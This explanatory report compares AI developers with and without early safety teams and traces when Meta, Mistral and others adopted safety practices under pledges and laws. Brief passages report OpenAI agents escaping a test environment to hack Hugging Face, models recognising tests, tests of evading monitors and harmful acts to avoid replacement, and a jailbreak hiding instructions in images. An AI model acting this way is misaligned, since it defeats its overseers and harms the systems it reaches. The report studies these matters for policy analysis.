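# AI developers without early safety teams: which safety practices they adopted, and what that shows about the influence of early safety researchers

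## What does the comparison test, and who is in it?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers never intended. The field was small in the 2010s, and few companies paid anyone to work in it. Two that did were OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014. Former OpenAI staff founded a third, Anthropic, in 2021. Before they had a widely used chat model, all three companies employed researchers who worked mainly on the risks of advanced AI. Meta, the French company Mistral, Elon Musk's company xAI and the main Chinese developers did not.

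Most of the developers without early safety researchers have since adopted some of the same practices. They train their models on people's judgements and try to provoke bad behaviour before release, and a few publish policies about dangerous abilities. One explanation is that people who joined AI labs early to work on safety deserve much of the credit, because they set norms that the industry would otherwise have lacked or adopted later. Another is that companies would have adopted these practices anyway, because customers wanted well-behaved products and governments wanted reassurance.

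The answer matters, for example, to someone who worries about AI and is choosing between a job at a lab and a job in government. That person has to guess how much difference a safety researcher makes inside a company.

The claim also combines two different predictions. If the industry would never have adopted the norms, then developers without early safety researchers should still lack them, except where someone has forced them to adopt them. If the industry would only have adopted the norms later, those developers should show a delay, and we would then need to ask how long it was and whether it did any harm. A two-year delay in testing whether models can help with biological weapons matters little if the models of those two years could not help, but a great deal if they could.

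### Why look at developers without early safety teams

Nobody can observe how the 2010s would have gone without early safety researchers, so the closest available comparison is a company that built similar products in those years without them.

If Meta had begun publishing safety tests with its models in the same month as OpenAI, with no law requiring it and no OpenAI document to copy, that would be strong evidence that companies releasing chat models tend to report on safety anyway, and OpenAI's researchers would deserve little credit for the practice. If Meta had instead begun three years later, shortly before a legal deadline, the delay would be evidence that the early researchers had influence, but it would also matter where the law came from. The researchers would have contributed to the law if legislators based it on what OpenAI and Anthropic already did, and contributed less if legislators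 were responding to public alarm and would have written much the same requirement anyway.

The comparison therefore needs a careful record of the outside pressures on each developer when it adopted a practice, as well as the adoption date. Even a good record leaves two problems. Developers read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so influence spreads between companies (spillover). And a company that hired safety researchers in 2016 may already have cared more about risk than one that did not (a selection effect).

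### Practices, norms and influence

A safety practice is something a developer observably does, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Statements of concern don't count, because they are easy to make. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026, in which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies. They judged that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from how the companies behaved commercially and on legislation. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both had early safety teams, so having one does not make a company's statements reliable evidence of its conduct.

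A safety norm is a practice that developers feel expected to follow unless they have an excuse. We can test for one by looking at what happens when a developer skips the practice. When Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a safety document, critics complained, and Google published one some weeks later. The complaints are better evidence of a norm than companies quietly following the practice, however many do. The release also shows that a company with an early safety team can break a norm.

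Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the people or teams in question. A researcher who is first to invent a method has almost no counterfactual influence if somebody else would have invented it a month later. Someone who persuades a reluctant chief executive to delay a release may have a lot, even without inventing anything.

Five practices make up the record:

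- Training with human feedback means adjusting a model using people's judgements of which of its answers are better.
- Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly in order to find and fix its weaknesses.
- Safety reporting at release means publishing, along with a model, a document (usually under the name "system card") that reports its safety tests and known risks.
- A published safety framework is a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for, such as serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what it will do if it finds them.
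- Outside testing before release means letting people from outside the company, such as a government institute, examine a model before the public can use it.

Some of the five practices demand more of a company than others. Any company that wants to sell a chatbot has reason to train it with human feedback, whereas a safety framework publicly commits the company to spend money or hold back a product in circumstances it cannot foresee.

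### The two groups

Here, an "early safety team" is a group employed mainly to work on the risks of advanced AI, in place before the developer released its first widely used chat model. The early-team labs are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The comparison labs are Meta, Mistral, xAI and the main Chinese developers.

| Developer | Founding date | First dedicated safety staff | First widely used chat model |
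|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | 2016 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind; merged with Google Brain in 2023 | About 2016 | Bard, March 2023 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | At founding | Claude, March 2023 |
| Meta | 2004; AI research lab from 2013 | No early safety team; staff for content moderation and responsible AI | Llama 2 Chat, July 2023 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | No early safety team | Le Chat, February 2024 |
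| xAI | March 2023 | No early safety team; an outside safety adviser from 2023 | Grok, November 2023 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | No early safety team | DeepSeek app, January 2025 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | No early safety team | Tongyi Qianwen (Qwen), April 2023 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 2019 | No early safety team | ChatGLM, March 2023 |

The staffing dates are less exact than the others, since a team can begin as one or two people with other duties. "Widely used" is also a judgement. DeepSeek had released chat models since late 2023, but few people outside the field had heard of the company until its app became popular in January 2025.

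The founding dates weaken the comparison. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek did not exist until 2023, after ChatGPT had already shown what a chat model was and roughly how to build one, so they could not have hired a safety team in 2016. xAI released Grok about eight months after its founding, and Mistral released Le Chat after about ten. These companies lacked an early safety team partly because they were new. Meta and Alibaba are the fairer test because they had years and plenty of money to build such a team and did not.

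The groups are not cleanly separated, either. Meta employed thousands of people to moderate content on Facebook and Instagram, and it had a responsible-AI team that worked on matters such as fairness. This was safety work in an ordinary sense, but Meta had no group focused mainly on what much more capable systems might do. The Future of Life Institute describes a two-layer safety arrangement at Alibaba Cloud, with one layer in the team that builds the Qwen models and another in the company's security team. The institute's reviewers, using material up to June 2026, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, although Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had advised the company since its launch.

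People also moved between the groups. Arthur Mensch, who co-founded Mistral, came from DeepMind, and his two co-founders came from Meta. Musk co-founded OpenAI before he founded xAI, whose founding staff included people who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. These founders knew what their old employers did about safety, so ignorance is an unlikely reason for leaving a practice out. The early-team labs are not independent of one another either, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Early teams also don't always last. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems smarter than people.

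### What outsiders asked of Western developers, and when

Six instruments mattered most. Two of them are law.

- **21 July 2023: the White House commitments.** Seven companies, among them Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the Biden administration that they would test models before release, using outside experts for part of the work, and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. The promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and most had no deadline. Eight more companies joined in September. The government's fact sheet, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers were in neither round. The commitments were voluntary and no statute has ever enforced them.

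- **21 May 2024: the Seoul commitments.** At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks. They were to do it before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and the companies undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it below them. Meta, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai signed alongside the early-team labs. The Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as not having signed. These commitments are also voluntary, and a company that missed the deadline faced nothing worse than criticism.

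- **2 August 2025: the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.** From this date, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Heavier duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, escape some of the paperwork but none of the systemic-risk duties. A Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to comply, and it includes a safety framework and a report on each model. Signing it is optional, while the Act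 binds everyone. Mistral signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the Act's timetable the Commission could fine providers from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027.

- **1 January 2026: California's SB 53.** The governor signed this law on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the thresholds. The law covers developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and saves its fullest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The large developers must publish a safety framework every year. All covered developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15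 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. The law is in force, although the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) notes that some provisions start later.

- **2 June 2026: early government access.** President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to let the government see their models before release. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the voluntary review period had shrunk from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30. A month before, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate their models ahead of release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in August 2024. Companies may decline, but the request still carries weight: in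 Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm advises developers to consider building the 30 days into their release plans.

- **29 September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.** Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The title is misleading, since, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers: controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally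 binding.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when its signatories met the administration's AI task force. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee hold a first compliance review by the January date. SpaceX appears in the December list in place of xAI, which it bought in February 2026. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

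The December deadline is the most interesting date for the comparison. By then, the accord calls for Meta and SpaceX to have something close to what has separated them from the early-team labs, a standing group of employees whose job is safety. The accord's internal team checks that controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds, so a company could meet the requirement with a handful of compliance officers. The early teams at OpenAI and DeepMind instead did research, much of it in areas where nobody had yet designed controls to check.

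### How firm the law is

SB 53 matters here because it comes close to making three of the five practices legal duties, and because of where its contents came from. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that developers may publish the transparency report as part of a system card, a document that OpenAI and others were already releasing. Large developers must summarise in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of third parties. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, lists the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks among the subjects that a safety framework must address, which falls short of requiring outside testing. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

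*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the design as trusting companies to choose and carry out their own risk management, while requiring them to disclose the evidence and giving government bodies the power to verify it. This complicates counting adoptions, because a developer with no safety tradition can satisfy much of the law with a thin framework it devised itself. The contents of Meta's and xAI's frameworks therefore reveal more than the fact that the companies published them.

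Still, the timing suggests that the law influenced the labs' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or expanded such frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. These include labs with early safety teams as well as comparison labs, so the legal pressure was not limited to labs that lagged on safety.

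The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as states that have followed California in enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 53 is still California's only AI safety law that binds developers, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). SB 813 sets up state-approved auditors, but companies don't have to hire them. AB 1405 applies to auditors, who must register from 2029.

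Much stricter rules have been proposed in California but are not yet binding. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. If it passed in that form, SB 53 could lose its force within a couple of years of taking effect.

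These instruments did not apply equally to all the comparison labs. Meta has joined or been subject to nearly everything on the list since July 2023. xAI first joined with the Seoul commitments. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and is subject to EU rules, but it joined neither the 2023 commitments nor the 2026 accord. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed none of the Western pledges and, apart from the EU's rules for models on its market, are mainly subject to Chinese rules. Because the labs faced different demands, American political pressure is a plausible explanation if Meta adopted a practice and Mistral did not.

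### Customers, scandals and usefulness

Pressure from customers, unlike a law, has no date on which it takes effect. A bank that gives its clients a chatbot does not want it to insult them or leak their data, so it will ask the developer how the chatbot was tested. This gives every developer with business customers a reason to red-team, whether or not anyone on its staff has worried about losing control of AI. Few banks ask whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, so customers give developers less reason to test for that.

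Scandals prompt action faster. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. Pho (2026) had reported in September, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover the incident. The suit is based on the state's unfair-competition law and on public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

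The scandal had effects beyond OpenAI. Mascellino connects the accord's language about models that hack, or access systems they should not, to a series of disclosures from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had safety teams from the start, so part of what now pushes Meta and SpaceX towards internal safety teams is a set of failures at labs that already had them. This is a form of influence, but not really the kind the claim describes.

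Commercial usefulness is the pressure hardest to separate from the early researchers' influence. Human feedback turned models that continued a piece of text into assistants that follow instructions, and no chat company could ignore the technique once ChatGPT had shown how well it sold. The public record looks the same whether a developer adopted it for this reason or out of concern for safety. The motives for publishing a safety framework are easier to infer, because frameworks bring in little money. When a company without an early safety team publishes one, the likelier reasons are a pledge, a law, embarrassment or conviction. Pledges and laws have dates that can be compared with the framework's.

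## What did Meta adopt, and when?

Meta, then called Facebook, founded its AI research lab, FAIR, in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. The lab published its papers and much of its code. LeCun publicly dismissed the fear that AI might escape human control, while OpenAI and DeepMind hired people to study that problem, so Meta's lack of an early safety team was probably deliberate.

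Meta later adopted many of the same practices anyway. One explanation is that any company of its size would adopt them because of product safety, law and the wish to avoid scandal. Another is that Meta was late to adopt the practices that address catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control, and did so because it had pledged to, in a form that other companies had designed. Each explanation fits some of the steps Meta took.

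### Llama 2

Two of Meta's releases went badly before its first widely used chat model. In November 2022 it put Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, on the web, then withdrew the demo after three days because it wrote convincing nonsense. In February 2023 it offered a language model called LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody leaked the model's weights, its trained parameters. In June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of misuse. Meanwhile, OpenAI's ChatGPT had shown that many people wanted an assistant that followed instructions.

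Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for most commercial uses, with a paper on how it had trained and tested the model. Annotators wrote about 27,500 example answers for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its answers more than 1.4 million times. Meta used the comparisons to train two reward models, one to predict how helpful people would find an answer and one to predict how safe they would find it. It used separate models because the most helpful answer to a dangerous question may be the least safe.

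More than 350 employees, contractors and outside vendors took part in red-teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. Meta measured progress by the number of prompts per person per hour that drew a forbidden answer, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds for the smallest model. The red team also checked whether the model could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta called the findings marginal and gave few details.

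The White House commitments came three days after the release, so they cannot explain work that took months. But the methods drew heavily on work by the labs with early safety teams. Meta trained its reward models partly on comparison data that OpenAI and Anthropic had published. One of its safety techniques, context distillation, came from Anthropic. In this technique, the developer puts a safety instruction in front of a question, then trains the model to give the resulting answer without the instruction. Four months before the release, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 had described tests of whether the model would help with weapons.

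### Purple Llama and the tests of Llama 3

In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was breaking up its responsible-AI team, moving most of the staff to its generative-AI product group and others to its AI infrastructure group. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI. The move put safety staff alongside the people whose products they were meant to check, which can make their advice more useful, but it also removed a team that could object from outside the product group.

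Purple Llama followed on 7 December 2023. The name refers to the security habit of combining a "red" attacking team with a "blue" defending one. The package contained two free tools:

- Llama Guard is a model that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs for such things as violence, sexual content, illegal weapons and advice on self-harm.
- CyberSecEval is a set of tests of whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. Meta ran it on seven models, its own and OpenAI's. On average they suggested vulnerable code about 30% of the time and complied with 53% of requests to help with an attack.

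Meta tied the tools to the risks named in the White House commitments, so the pledge probably influenced their timing or at least their presentation. But businesses that build on Llama need a content filter and secure code regardless of the pledge. Besides adopting others' security practices, Meta later developed more tools of its own, including a test of how well models repair software flaws.

Meta's 2024 tests of Llama 3 came closer to covering the risks that worried the labs with early safety teams. By then Meta had a particular reason to run such tests, because it could not take back the weights it published and so had more to lose than its American rivals if officials decided that open models were dangerous. President Biden had ordered a study of the risks of open-weight models in October 2023, California's legislature was debating SB 1047, and Meta signed the Seoul commitments in May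 2024.

Its July 2024 paper reported two uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. In one, 62 Meta volunteers, half hacking experts and half novices, attempted a simulated cyberattack first with only the internet and then with Llama as well. In the other, teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with only the internet and some with Llama too. Experts scored the plans on each stage, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. Neither study found a significant improvement from using Llama.

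A study of 62 people can easily miss a modest effect, and Meta had an interest in finding none. But these were real dangerous-capability evaluations, and Meta ran them before it had a safety framework and before any law required them.

### The framework and the European Code

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the opening of the Paris summit, the deadline that the Seoul signatories had accepted. The change log in the framework's successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, gives the same date. Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

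The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It sorted models into three levels of risk. Meta would stop developing models at the highest level, not release those at the middle level, and release those at the lowest. Unlike its rivals, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the abilities that would lead to them. A risk counted only if it was plausible, catastrophic, impossible to bring about with existing tools, and either immediate or beyond repair. The original standard for the highest level was also hard to meet, since the model had to "uniquely enable" an attack.

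Meta revised the document once, apparently on 14 July 2025, before replacing it. Meta's version 1.1 (2025) appears in AGORA, a public database of AI policies, under the original February date. The company's own change log omits the revision, going straight from February 2025 to April 2026.

On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign the EU's Code of Practice. He argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had accepted voluntary pledges in Washington and Seoul that let it write its own rules, but the Code specified in detail what a framework and a model report must contain, and a regulator could check both. The refusal suggests that Meta's willingness to make safety commitments depended on how much control it kept.

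### The new lab and its safety staff

Meta had meanwhile rebuilt its AI organisation, as Goldman (2025) reported on 30 June in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org*. All of Meta's AI teams now belonged to Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, became chief AI officer (McKay, *Meta Goes All-In on 'Superintelligence'*). Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale.

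The overhaul was meant to help Meta catch up. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) traces it to the "disastrous" release of Llama 4 in April 2025. The paper adds that the Scale deal brought Meta the best people from Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, which had built tests for other companies' models. Meta therefore acquired much of its specialist safety staff through a deal meant to make its models more capable. By April 2026 it had a standing group for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, months before the White House accord called for an internal safety team.

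Meta also had problems with ordinary product safety in the same period. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages, and Senator Hawley opened an investigation. This weakens the view that product safety alone would have led Meta to good practice, because the company had more experience moderating harmful content than almost any other and still needed a scandal to correct the guidelines.

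### Muse Spark and the rules of April 2026

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from the new lab, and announced a rewritten framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The biggest addition was loss of control, which Meta defines as people no longer being able to direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system and having no feasible way to regain that ability.

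Meta looks for the failure of two safeguards, the ability to judge a model's safety before release and the ability to monitor it in use, rather than trying to list the disasters that might follow. In the first stage of testing, a model reaches a checkpoint if, for example, it can reliably finish software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or pursue a hidden side task without doing its main task much worse. It then faces harder tests, such as whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer or evade a monitor undetected. If the results show that the model could contribute substantially to a dangerous scenario, Meta rates the risk at least high, then does further analysis to decide whether it is critical, the top level.

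Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* runs to more than 150 pages and gives the results. Meta rated the loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower", mainly because the model was not capable enough at long, independent work. Two scores are worth setting beside the framework's own example limits, which apply once a model has reached certain abilities:

| Test | What it measures | Meta's limit | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
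|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honesty under pressure (higher is better) | At least 40% | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful acts by a model working as an agent, for example to avoid being replaced (lower is better) | At most 50% | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

Muse Spark passed the second test by a little over two points, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models did not misbehave at all. Google's model would have failed, so having an early safety team does not guarantee a good score. Meta measured loss of control partly with tests that outside safety researchers had made. Anthropic designed the second test, and the Center for AI Safety and Scale built MASK.

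Meta also hired Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. Apollo found that Muse Spark identified tests as tests more often than any model it had examined before. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Meta then found that this recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. It acknowledged that behavioural tests could not rule out the possibility that a model was clever enough to make its results look credible.

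Chemical and biological weapons were the more pressing concern. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would help someone make them, and rated it "high" risk. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. On BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse hazardous biology questions, the deployed system refused 98% of the time, against 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4. But attackers who adapted over several turns of conversation got past Muse Spark's defences 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude.

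The report is dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the launch. Meta had said on launch day that it was publishing the report, and in its framework it promises one "in a timely manner".

### Law and the wording of the framework

California's SB 53 took effect three months before Meta rewrote its framework, and the new text follows the law closely in places. In line with the law's provisions, Meta will send authorities summaries of the risks from models that it uses only internally, protect employees who report dangers, and publish a reason for every change to the framework. It also adopts SB 53's figure of 10^26 training operations as one definition of a frontier model. The EU Code seems to have influenced the framework too, although Meta had refused to sign it. Meta will reassess the framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework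 has become inadequate, which is very nearly the Code's rule.

Other changes gave Meta more flexibility. The change log replaces "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" as the response to critical risk, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as the response to high risk. These labels overstate the difference, because the 2025 version reserved stopping for a risk that Meta could not mitigate, and the new one still forbids further development unless the risk is acceptable. However, Meta also lowered the threshold for a dangerous rating, and a model now only has to "substantially contribute" to an attack to meet it.

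The chief AI officer decides whether to release a model, with support from a director of alignment and risk. The chief AI officer also runs the lab that builds the models, and the framework gives no outside body a veto. Meta's board oversees compliance in general. Safety staff can therefore find problems and argue about them, but they have to persuade someone who is also responsible for catching up with OpenAI.

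### From open to closed, and partly back

Muse Spark was also the first of Meta's leading models whose weights the public could not download. *Life After Llama* describes the change as a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built on Llama. The change also gave Meta safety tools it had never had with its best models, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block accounts and repair weaknesses after release. Meta's defence against the "high" biological risk in April depended partly on such monitoring.

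Meta has also released a model in stages. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026, it held back the strongest reasoning mode until it had finished additional safety testing, according to *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The delay was meant to be short, but it is one of the few times Meta has visibly given up a commercial benefit for a safety test.

The new products also brought more familiar problems. Muse, a personal agent that acts on a user's behalf, gives each user a dedicated virtual machine. In September an outside researcher in Meta's bug bounty, which pays people who report vulnerabilities, found a flaw that could have let an attacker reach a user's machine. Meta then strengthened its safety warning, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). This is normal product safety work, and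 it requires no theory about advanced AI.

Zuckerberg has not adopted the outlook of the early safety teams. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he complained that many AI developers were filled with "doom" and called a balance of power the foundation of safety. He worries that a few institutions will control superintelligence, and open models are part of his answer. According to Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, he also proposed a system of safety governance involving an independent board. Seven weeks later he signed the White House accord, which requires something similar.

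On 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). It was the second open-weight model in the Muse series, after the much smaller Glimmer, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026). Meta kept its best model closed. Three days earlier, it had offered its most capable models through its own service (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, where Meta can't monitor its use. Meta gave it extra safety training and reported that it met the thresholds for release in what the company now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta also published a model card with detailed results and promised a fuller evaluation report.

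That fuller report should be the best test so far of how seriously Meta takes its own rules. In April, Meta needed safeguards to bring a related model down from "high" biological risk, but people who download a model can often remove its refusals with a little further training. Under the April framework, Meta must assume that attackers will try this. It has to show either that Muse Spark Open falls below the "high" level without safeguards or that its safeguards survive such tampering.

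### Which explanation fits which step

| Step | Date | Pressure just before it | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and red-teaming for Llama 2 | July 2023 | ChatGPT's success, the LLaMA leak, the senators' letter | Product safety and reputation |
| Purple Llama | December 2023 | White House commitments | Product safety, with the pledge affecting the timing |
| Weapons and hacking studies for Llama 3 | July 2024 | Seoul commitments, debate over open weights | Reputation and the threat of law |
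| Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Deadline set at Seoul | Pledge, in a form others designed |
| Loss-of-control rules and tests | April 2026 | SB 53, staff hired from Scale | Law, and methods others designed |

Product safety explains Meta's early steps well. Meta would surely have trained its chat models on human feedback without any safety researchers on its staff, though it might have had to work out more of the method itself. The weapons checks for Llama 2 are harder to explain this way, because Meta ran them before it made any pledge and ordinary customers weren't asking for them. OpenAI's published example and Meta's fear of another scandal like the leak are both likely influences.

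Loss of control is the strongest case for the other explanation. Customers had little reason to ask about it in 2023, and Meta's leaders doubted the risk. Meta added it to the framework three years after OpenAI reported testing whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and only once a law covered the subject and Meta had hired people who knew how to test for it.

The delay may have done little harm. If Muse Spark was too weak to escape control in 2026, Meta's earlier models almost certainly were too. But nobody at Meta could have been sure of that when the company published those models' weights.

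## What did Mistral and xAI adopt, and when?

Mistral and xAI, unlike Meta, were too young to have built an early safety team, but each had something that might have taken its place. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity. Mistral's founders doubted that, but their company is French, so the EU's AI Act applies to it in its home market, and it signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice.

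If a worried founder is enough to produce good safety practices, xAI's should resemble those of the labs that had early safety teams, and if pledges and law are enough, Mistral's should have caught up by now.

### Mistral's first models

Mistral's founders knew how large labs worked. Arthur Mensch had co-written DeepMind's influential 2022 paper on how much data a language model of a given size needs, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had helped build LLaMA at Meta. According to Mistral's website, the company hired its first employee on 5 June 2023 and released its first model, Mistral 7B, less than four months later, on 27 September.

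Anyone could download Mistral 7B, and Mistral said that the chat version had no moderation mechanism. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, collected its answers to 178 dangerous or offensive questions and found that it would readily explain, for example, how to kill one's wife. Two months before the release, Meta had published a paper describing its red-teaming of Llama 2. Two of Mistral's founders were former Meta researchers, so the company almost certainly knew what safety work it was leaving out. This counts against the idea that any company releasing a chat model will make it safe as a matter of course, although Mistral offered the chat version as a demonstration and had no consumer product yet.

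In October 2023 Mistral published a paper that included a short instruction developers could put before every conversation, telling the model to behave with care. With it, the model refused all 175 harmful requests in Mistral's own test, but anyone running the model could leave it out. When Mistral began selling access to its models that December, it offered the instruction as a setting that was off by default.

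Mistral has mostly kept to this approach of treating safety as something customers can add. In November 2024, eleven months after Meta released Llama Guard for the same purpose, it launched a moderation service that sorts text into categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank, noted that Mistral could point only to this service, and not to any testing of what its models were capable of. In 2026 Mistral added a small classifier that checks both images and text and is free for anyone to download (Mistral, *Introducing Shieldstral*).

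Customer demand is enough to explain these tools. Mistral sells to companies such as HSBC and BMW, which need to keep their chatbots from embarrassing them and want to choose the rules themselves.

Mistral was also one of the first companies to sign an industry pledge against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, in April 2024, as described in Mistral's *Child abuse prevention*. A year later, Euronews (2025) reported a study in which Enkrypt AI hid harmful instructions inside images and gave them to two Mistral models. Enkrypt found the models about 60 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce text on child sexual exploitation. Enkrypt sells protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to look for alarming results, but that alone can't explain so wide a gap.

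### Signatures without a published framework

Mistral did not publish a safety framework by the Seoul deadline of February 2025, although the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls for signatories to publish one to show that they are developing AI responsibly.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve companies with published frontier AI safety policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The twelve include ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories. Mistral, IBM and Samsung are among the six signatories not included. The Future of Life Institute found no Mistral framework in evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, and Mistral has apparently not published one since.

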